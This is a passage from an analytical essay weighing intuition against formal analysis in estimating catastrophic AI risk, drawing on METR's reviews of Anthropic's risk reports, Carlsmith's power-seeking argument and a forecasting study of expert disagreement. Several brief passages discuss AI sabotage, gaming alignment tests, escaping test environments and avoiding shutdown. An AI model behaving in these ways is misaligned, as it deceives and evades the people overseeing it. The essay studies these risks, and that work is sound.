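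Much of the 2026 research is about choosing better supervision. *DC-W2S* (2026), which deals with reasoning in biology, selects the most useful examples from a set with many wrong labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates, before the student's training begins, when a weak teacher should be trusted, and describes the results as "near-lossless". *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what their students inherit from them instead of by how accurate they are. The kind of errors a supervisor makes can matter more than the number, because a student can treat scattered mistakes as noise but may learn a mistake that the supervisor always repeats.

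Other results are less encouraging. Myeongho Jeon and colleagues found in 2025 that the basic method often fails when the weak supervisor labels examples of a different kind from those it learned on, and the strong model can end up worse than its supervisor. They improved the results considerably by combining several weak supervisors and letting the strong model learn which to rely on. But people supervising a superhuman system would often be judging unfamiliar things, and they might all share the same blind spots.

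These experiments count against the idea that a student can never outperform its supervisor. They are much weaker evidence about control, because they measure whether a strong model learns the task, not whether it would accept correction if it had other aims. Researchers also need correct answers to measure success, so they know least about tasks that no person can grade. In experiments that set a supervisor against a stronger opponent, oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows.

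### Reviews of the risk from current models

The closest thing to an overall assessment of today's systems comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and checks companies' claims about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic thought its models unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

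Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

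METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's claim in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence indicated that the models couldn't do this, but it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

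This reassurance lasts only as long as the limits do. Parents can keep medicine from a toddler by putting it on a high shelf, but they will need a lock when she learns to climb. The limits on AI are already changing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

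METR's conclusion is equally consistent with the control intuition and with the view that developers will learn to control more capable systems in time. To decide between them, researchers would need to measure whether a capable system would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of such risks "nascent" and points out that there is no settled way to measure them. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she notes that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well because it is well-behaved or because its training taught it to pass the tests.

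## What to believe when the intuition and the analysis disagree

METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the evidence for it. They could do both because Anthropic had written its argument down. Nobody can assess a feeling of alarm this way, so there is a good case for going with a careful analysis when it conflicts with the control intuition. But most analyses of AI risk also depend on intuitions.

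### Why analysis deserves a head start

People can check a written argument and fix the part that is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this happened with a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had argued that its collisions would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and the Moon and stars are still there. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroyed planets, any observer would be living on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

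Writing also gives each side time to find the weak step in the other's argument. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker replied that live debates seemed confrontational rather than truth-seeking. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about live debates and answered in writing.

Intuition has a poor record in mathematics. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap to the remaining door. Swapping wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong the car is behind that remaining door. Yet most people feel sure that swapping makes no difference. When Marilyn vos Savant explained the answer in a magazine column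 in 1990, thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to tell her she was wrong. Paul Erdős, one of the twentieth century's great mathematicians, accepted the answer only after seeing a computer simulation.

Physics has similar cases. For example, heavy things seem like they should fall faster than light ones. Galileo asked what would happen if someone tied a light stone to a heavy one. If the intuition were right, the light stone would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. The intuition contradicts itself, and anyone could have worked this out without an experiment.

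These examples are unusually favourable to analysis, though. Everybody accepts the rules of the game show, and anyone who doubts the answer can test it by playing a hundred times with three cups and a coin. People who analyse AI risk have no agreed assumptions to start from and can't test their conclusions with repeated trials.

### The demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who worry about AI have not done enough of this work. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he discussed a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who put the chance of doom above 80 percent. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found the paper so forceful. He asked for a proper model with at least two assumptions. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please for a while. The second was that people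 can reward AIs for good work through contracts, as they do with employees.

The next month, Cowen widened the demand on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) quotes in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain. An online post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him as saying on air that he had asked many well-informed people for a model of how the world is supposed to end, and found that nobody had made one in about 20 years of serious discussion. With COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, even dislike them, and compare them with data.

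Some people in the field shared the complaint about scrutiny, though not the demand for equations. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher there, supports more work on AI safety but thinks the classic arguments had been examined too little, given the money and careers people had staked on them.

One commenter on the post about Cowen imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a model, tested against data, of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants might pose to ground sloths' descendants. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who saw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about chimpanzees' descendants inventing weapons. Another commenter thought that any mathematics about AI risk at this stage would be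 a "pretense of knowledge".

One commenter built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception outgrows human oversight. The commenter sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems fair, since the decline in alignment comes from assuming that deception will outgrow oversight, which the two sides dispute.

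*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents a much more developed model, in which a benevolent planner decides how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for the rapid growth that AI could bring. The planner would give up a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and may prefer not to build such AI at all if the risk can't be eliminated. The exception is when there is no upper limit on how good life can get, because the gains may then outweigh the danger.

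This result is useful for deciding what to do given a risk, but the chance of extinction is one of the model's assumptions. Growiec and Prettner give their reasons for expecting an AI takeover in prose. Those reasons include the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, so the equations won't persuade a reader who already rejects those arguments. Readers can use a model like this to see which assumptions they dispute, which is much of what Cowen asked for, but he also wanted the model tested against data, and that can't be done here.

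By September 2026 Cowen was asking people worried about AI for predictions that others could invest in. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answered that people concerned about safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful and then disastrous should want to own shares in AI companies for now. Market bets can therefore test the capability premise, but they are much worse at testing the harm premise, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

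### No model, no danger?

Cowen and Alexander clashed in March 2023, before Cowen demanded a model. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility like every other imagined future, and that we should go ahead with AI. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander objected to the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He argued that we would not relax if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, even though we would have no idea what it would do.

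Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's reasoning and rejected three candidates:

- **Disasters like this are rare.** Major inventions have never killed everyone, but more intelligent successor species have arguably replaced their predecessors every time, so the answer depends on which past cases someone counts.
- **Doom is one possibility among a hundred.** This gives a 1 percent chance only if all hundred are equally likely, and anyone can shrink the figure by inventing more of them.
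- **Without proof, the chance is zero.** Early in the COVID pandemic, some people treated the absence of studies showing that the virus spread between humans as a reason to think it didn't.

The reply about proof also answers the later demand for a model. A danger may lack a model because it isn't real or because it is hard to model. A missing model is good evidence of safety only if we would expect to have one by now were the danger real. Engineers can model the load on a bridge, so a claim that the bridge will fall deserves suspicion if no engineer's calculations support it. Nobody could have calculated the danger to the ground sloths, so the lack of a model would not have been good evidence that they were safe.

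Alexander goes too far when he adds that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50 percent. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50 percent chance, because at most one of them is true. The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the future, which was his own complaint about the list of a hundred possibilities. His 33 percent estimate for extinction is a judgement he reached by thinking about the question at length, not a consequence of uncertainty.

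### Hume and long chains of reasoning

Cowen's agnosticism has a precedent in the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who argued that we learn what causes what only from experience. Someone who had never seen gunpowder burn couldn't work out that it would explode just by thinking about it. On this view, people who have never encountered a superhuman machine can't deduce what one would do. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume also warned planners against relying on too long a chain of consequences, because "something is sure to happen, that will disconcert his reasoning".

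Cowen adds a reason to expect such chains of argument to end in pessimism. It is easier to describe how things fall apart than how they hold together, so the longer people argue about an uncertain future, the gloomier they get. A person in 1450 could easily have imagined printed books spreading heresy and throwing Europe into turmoil, but would have found it far harder to describe the institutions that eventually let people live with printing.

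This is a good argument against being 95 percent sure of catastrophe after reading a chain of premises. It applies equally to people who are almost sure of safety, because they haven't encountered a superhuman machine either. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that future evidence will rightly convince her that the risk of catastrophe is at least 5 percent. Then her estimate today must be at least 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. Anyone who takes Hume seriously should expect to be surprised, and so should avoid probabilities very close to zero or one.

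Hume also gives us some reason to trust the control intuition, since it has at least some support from experience of people and animals, while a nine-step argument has no such basis. But he gives no assurance that a habit of expectation will apply to something as different as a superhuman machine.

People have sometimes reasoned correctly about things no one had yet observed. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, nine years before anyone produced one. Waiting to see one before thinking about bombs would have been a mistake. But Szilard was extending a science that experiments had tested thoroughly, and no comparable science of superhuman machines exists. His example is a better reason to take an argument seriously than to assign its conclusion a high probability.

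### Six judgements multiplied together

An analysis of AI risk may rely on intuition much more than it appears to. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a good example, though now somewhat dated. It gives each of its six premises a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
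| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
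| The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The numbers in the middle column are judgements, although multiplying them is analysis. Carlsmith introduces each with "I'm going to say". He supports them with many pages of argument, but no calculation leads from that argument to 40 percent rather than 25 or 60. He calls the estimates subjective and unstable, and reports that his central answer moved between about 1 and 10 percent with his mood and whatever was on his mind. When he used low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

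The report also starts from something very close to the control intuition, the idea that building agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire". Carlsmith finds the comparison between humans and other animals suggestive but far from airtight. He is still somewhat worried, and the six premises are his attempt to make that worry precise.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Some of the original inputs look even more outdated now. AI systems already outperform people at research mathematics. Growiec and Prettner report that in April 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people was 2032. Changing only the first premise's probability, from 65 to 95 percent, raises the original overall estimate from 5.1 to about 7.5 percent.

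Because Carlsmith separated his judgements, a reader can change one and keep the rest. Other researchers can also investigate them one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches his premises to related claims and examines some of those claims. An intuitive estimate of "about 5 percent" gives researchers no separate judgements to examine, so Carlsmith's figure is much easier to improve, though it may be no more accurate.

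### Two ways to go wrong with many steps

Suppose a traveller has to catch three trains to reach a wedding, and each has an 80 percent chance of getting her to the next station in time. She feels about 80 percent confident of arriving, but all three trains must work, so her chance is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. People often make this mistake with stories about the future, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely.

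But 51 percent is too low for two reasons. Trains tend to run late together, for example when it snows. If the first is on time, the others probably have a 90 percent chance each, which makes the chance of catching all three 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65 percent. She could also miss a train and still get to the wedding by taxi. If that works half the time, her chance of arriving is 65 percent plus half of the other 35, or about 82 percent. Her first feeling was nearly right, although she reached it through a mistake.

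Yudkowsky calls the habit of multiplying many cautious estimates and trusting the tiny product the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith discusses this danger and names three ways it could affect his own argument:

- It is hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. Anyone judging the fifth premise has to picture a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to prevent it.
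- People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises drives the product down. If Carlsmith had split his argument into twelve steps and given each of the six extra ones 90 percent, his 5.1 percent would have become 2.7.
- The conclusion can be true when a premise is false. Someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, for instance, without any strong incentive.

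For the last of these reasons, Carlsmith describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and says he would add a percentage point or two. He also tested his figures by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. These also multiply to about 5 percent. The agreement is only partly reassuring because, as he admits, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

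An argument with many premises is better simplified by dropping the steps it doesn't need than by replacing them all with a single question such as "Will AI destroy us?" The single question hides every step that would have to happen. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that criticises outright dismissals of AI risk, drops steps by assuming that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI can't rapidly improve itself and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. It argues that a hostile AI could still be very dangerous because of its speed, memory and planning. The essay assumes that the AI is hostile, so it supports only part of the case, but a sceptic can no longer reject that part by doubting nanotechnology.

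### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An analyst who reports a risk of 0.1 percent has told us how likely the disaster is if her analysis is sound. Ord and colleagues, whose paper the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, give a rule for including the chance that it isn't:

estimate = (analysis's result × chance that it is sound) + (fallback × chance that it is flawed)

The fallback is the risk estimate we would hold if we learned that the analysis was flawed. Suppose the analysis gives 0.1 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that it is flawed, and our fallback is 25 percent. The combined estimate is 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0508, or about 5.1 percent. Of that, 5 percentage points come from the fallback and less than 0.1 from the analysis. If years of work on the analysis cut its result from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, the combined estimate would fall only to about 5.0 percent.

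A 20 percent chance of a flaw is not an especially harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in real use, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11 percent of the statistical results. They distinguish errors of calculation from two deeper kinds, errors in the model and errors in the theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons of force instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was missing a source of heat because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Arguments about superhuman AI rest on theory that is much less tested than the theory behind either of these calculations.

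The rule matters most for analyses that give extreme answers. If Carlsmith's argument gives 5 percent, the rule raises it to 9 percent with the same 20 percent chance of a flaw and the same fallback, which is less than double rather than fifty times higher. The rule also lowers very high estimates. The table applies it to a reassuring analysis that gives 0.1 percent and an alarming one that gives 80 percent.

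| Fallback | Chance of a flaw | Estimate after the reassuring analysis | Estimate after the alarming analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 20% | 5.1% | 69% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.28% | 64% |
| 25% | 90% | 23% | 31% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 8.9% |

The rule works the same way whether a person's fallback is low or high. If someone who starts at 1 percent thinks Hendrycks's argument has a 90 percent chance of being flawed, she can reasonably reject his estimate of 80 percent, but she should still move to about 9 percent. To stay near 1 percent, she would have to be far more certain that the argument is flawed. The same rule applies to a worried reader who meets a reassuring proof.

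The fallback has to come from outside the rule, and the control intuition is one possible source. Someone who bases the fallback only on the intuition should set it no higher than the intuition justifies, which depends on how often people would feel the same alarm about a safe machine. The fallback should also reflect the likely kind of flaw in the analysis. An analyst's conclusion may still be roughly right if she has probably just misplaced a decimal point, but we learn little from it if she has probably overlooked a whole way for the machine to escape.

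With these figures, no single analysis can bring the estimate below 5 percent as long as its chance of a flaw stays at 20 percent. A second, independent analysis can lower it further. If both give 0.1 percent and each has a 20 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 4 percent, and the estimate falls to about 1.1 percent. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments in this way, so that if one failed, the others could still hold. Two analyses from the same company, using the same tests on the same model, would lower the estimate far less because they would not be independent.

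### Being surer of the conclusion than of the premises

In a 1939 lecture, the philosopher G. E. Moore held up his hands and said this proved that external things exist. Sceptics had argued that nobody can know this. Moore's reply, in its general form, is that he was surer of having hands than of any premise in their arguments, so one of the premises must be false, even if he couldn't say which.

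In a valid argument, the premises guarantee the conclusion, so nobody can consistently be more confident that all the premises are true than that the conclusion is. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI is dangerous can give at most a 40 percent chance to the premises of a valid argument that it is safe. If she finds that she has given them 90 percent, she has to lower that figure or her estimate of the danger, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

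Sometimes it is right to keep the intuition and give up the premises. Zeno argued that Achilles could never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because whenever he reached the place where it had been, it would have moved on. Anyone who had watched a race knew that this was wrong, and they were entitled to say so more than two thousand years before mathematicians had a fully rigorous account of the infinite sums involved. The readers who wrote to vos Savant made the same kind of reply, but they were being stubborn, because they had little experience of game shows in which the host knows where the car is and always shows a goat, and they could have checked her argument in a few minutes.

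It is reasonable to keep a conviction despite an argument against it when the conviction comes from a lot of relevant experience and the argument is long or rests on doubtful premises. The control intuition is far weaker than Moore's belief that he has hands, but it can still be a reason to doubt a poor argument. Suppose a company offers a proof that its AI can't escape, and the proof assumes that no employee will help it. A worried reader may reasonably doubt the conclusion even before she finds that assumption on page 30. But she would be stubborn to reject the 20-round test in which a weak checker catches an all-powerful liar, because it is short and she can verify every step.

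The calm side makes Moorean replies too. Cowen advises people who are arguing themselves into believing in existential risk that at some point "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?) has to take over". The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper both distrusted grand predictions about society. Carlsmith shares some of this distrust, and has a sense that visions of the future as specific as his own are generally wrong. The distrust is based on real experience of a long record of failed prophecies. How far that record applies to AI depends on whether AI is one more invention like the printing press, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

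People who make this reply owe it to the other side to lower their confidence at least a little, look for the faulty premise, and be able to say what would change their minds. Someone who rejects ten unrelated arguments for the same conclusion, each time because he is surer of the opposite, is now protecting his conviction rather than using it as evidence.

### Adjusting each to the other

Moore's reply treats one side as fixed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested in 1955 that we justify rules of reasoning by checking that they fit the particular inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by checking that they fit the rules. When the two conflict, in his view, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls applied this method to justice in 1971 and called the result reflective equilibrium.

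Suppose a woman feels that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, but agrees with all six of Carlsmith's original probabilities, which multiply to about 5 percent. She goes back over the premises and realises that she judged the fifth without imagining a trillion dollars of damage. She raises it from 40 to 60 percent, which brings the product to 7.7 percent, and adds 2 points for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, for a total of 9.7. She then realises that her 30 percent came from picturing a machine that nobody was watching. She thinks most companies would watch theirs, so she lowers that estimate to 15 percent. The gap between her two estimates has shrunk from 25 points to about 5.

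This is the most sensible method when neither the intuition nor the analysis is very reliable, which is usually the case with AI. It takes time, so an official with an hour to decide may have to use a rough weighting instead. It is also the wrong method when one side is clearly better, as with the Monty Hall problem, where nobody should move halfway towards the letter writers who rejected the correct answer.

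The method becomes stubbornness when a person always revises the analysis to fit the intuition, or always does the reverse. If the woman had raised the probabilities of her six premises until they multiplied to 30 percent, she would only have restated her original feeling, but the result would have looked like independent support for it. An analyst who dismisses every uneasy reaction to his model as a bias makes the opposite mistake, since unease may be how an expert first notices that a model leaves something out.

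Consistency is not enough either. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs can fit together well, and two careful people who start with different intuitions about AI may each reconcile their intuitions with their analysis and still disagree widely. They are more likely to converge if they write down in advance what they expect of the next generation of models, such as whether more capable ones will resist correction more often, and agree to revise their views in light of the results.

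## Which side carries the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and it falls on whoever makes the claim that people don't accept by default. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries it, so a jury that hears no convincing evidence has to acquit. No such rule exists for AI, so two careful people may go on disagreeing because each thinks the other has something to prove. One wants proof that AI will destroy humanity, and the other wants proof that people will stay safe beside something smarter than they are.

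### Which claim is extraordinary

Both sides can appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that both groups accepted the maxim but applied it to different claims. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone, given that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go on surviving alongside machines smarter than itself.

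The control intuition has most of its influence on where people place the burden of proof, which they may do before looking at any evidence about AI. People who have the intuition treat harm as the normal result of building a smarter machine that nobody can control and want reasons to expect anything else, while people who lack it see the machine as one more invention and want reasons to expect disaster.

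One participant said that sceptics tend to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent items with a 50 percent chance each, the sceptic gets a 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, chance of extinction. The concerned person gets the same chance of survival, and so about a 94 percent chance of extinction. They use the same method and probabilities, and differ only in what they expect if any item on their list doesn't happen.

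Likelihood ratios show how much evidence the maxim requires. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 percent and a concerned person at 25 percent, the median starting estimates in the institute's study. Raising the sceptic to 25 percent would take evidence that is 333 times more probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. Lowering the concerned person to 0.1 percent would take equally strong evidence in the other direction. Given their starting estimates, each is right to ask for extraordinary evidence.

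The control intuition is far too weak as evidence to justify the gap between the sceptic's estimate and the concerned person's. Even with a likelihood ratio of 3, it would raise the sceptic's estimate only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. But if the concerned person's 25 percent comes mostly from the intuition, then the intuition explains most of the gap.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann. He proved that perfectly rational people must agree if they start with the same probabilities and everyone knows everyone else's current estimate, knows that the others know it, and so on. The paper adds that the assumption of identical starting points is problematic. Without it, two people can be fully rational, hear each other out and still disagree.

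Both starting points rest on a real record, but neither record includes a machine smarter than the people who built and own it. Humanity survived all those years without any such machine, and the animals that people displaced had not built or owned their successors. So neither side can fairly put the whole burden of proof on the other.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events. In a larger tournament the year before, all 11 had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker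 that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarise the other's view.

| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
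| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that someone develops powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Much of the fall from 25 to 20 percent came from events outside the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

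Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well either. At the end, each side listed what it thought were the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other side's own.

The two groups also agreed about much of the future. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, so nearly everyone accepted something close to the capability premise. The sceptics expected the last few tasks, robotics and widespread use to take much longer. They also thought killing every human would be hard even for a very capable machine. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from cases in which a cleverer species had wiped out others, and was more willing to rely on arguments with many steps.

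The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." As a group, they gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm spread over a thousand years, whereas the concerned group gave 40 percent and put most of it before 2100.

The study also defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over billions of powerless people would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, so the focus on extinction might be misleading. Part of the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent may therefore reflect disagreement about how completely AI would destroy humanity. That can't explain most of the gap,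 because the groups still gave estimates of 1 and 32 percent when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity.

### What would close the gap

Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

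Even this modest figure depends on the answer being "no". In that case the concerned participant would become less worried, and the gap between the pair would narrow to about 19 points. The gap would widen to about 30 points if the answer were "yes", because the concerned participant would become much more worried while the sceptic hardly moved.

Two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart, so a widening gap doesn't have to mean that anyone is being stubborn. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises one person's estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent and another's from 25 to 77 percent, which widens the gap between them from 25 percentage points to 76. Percentage points therefore give only a rough idea of how much a crux would settle.

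Some events would change one side's estimate of the risk but not the other's. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 2 percent, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Each group would also learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Participants also disagreed about whether some evidence would be a sign of higher or lower risk. Ten thought a year of more than 15 percent growth in the world economy would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk and four of neither. Such growth might mean that AI had become dangerously capable, or that people had learned to control it well enough to put it to work.

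The sceptics wanted demonstrations more than theory, and some now exist. The models that escaped from test environments in 2026 displayed part of what the METR question describes. They don't settle the question, since it requires all three abilities together. But a sceptic who said in 2023 that only real examples would count should by now be at least a little less sceptical.

A study of 22 people can show that long, well-informed discussion sometimes leaves a disagreement almost unchanged, but not how common either view is or which one is right. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly and could argue well, and such people may be less likely than most to change their minds. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer. The answers about cruxes were also unstable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider AI systems killing growing numbers of people in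 two separate events by 2030, they treated it as one of the most alarming signs. When they had an hour, the median participant said these events would lower the risk, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* that December. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, but modest results are common in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

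### How earlier forecasts turned out

If one side had a much better forecasting record, its starting point would deserve more trust. The institute can partly check this, because its 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about both the near and the distant future. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published in 2025, scores the 38 questions that had an answer by the middle of that year.

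Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
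| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This counts against the assumption of slow change, at least for AI's capabilities. But the same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, so it doesn't refute the assumption in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than they would have by predicting that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

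Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, which is the most useful result for the burden of proof. Someone who underestimated AI progress should now expect powerful AI sooner, which supports the capability premise. But predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether a superhuman machine would harm people, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that skill at one carries over to the other.

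### Where public arguments part ways

Forecasters in a study may argue differently from the people who shape public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. Their September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes, up to March of that year. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and to find where opposing arguments contradicted each other. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

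The guests seldom disagreed about values or present facts. About two-thirds of the disagreements from which others followed were over claims about causes and forecasts, although these claims made up only about 39 percent of the premises. Facts also made up 39 percent of the premises, but only 19 percent of those disagreements were about facts and 11 percent were about values.

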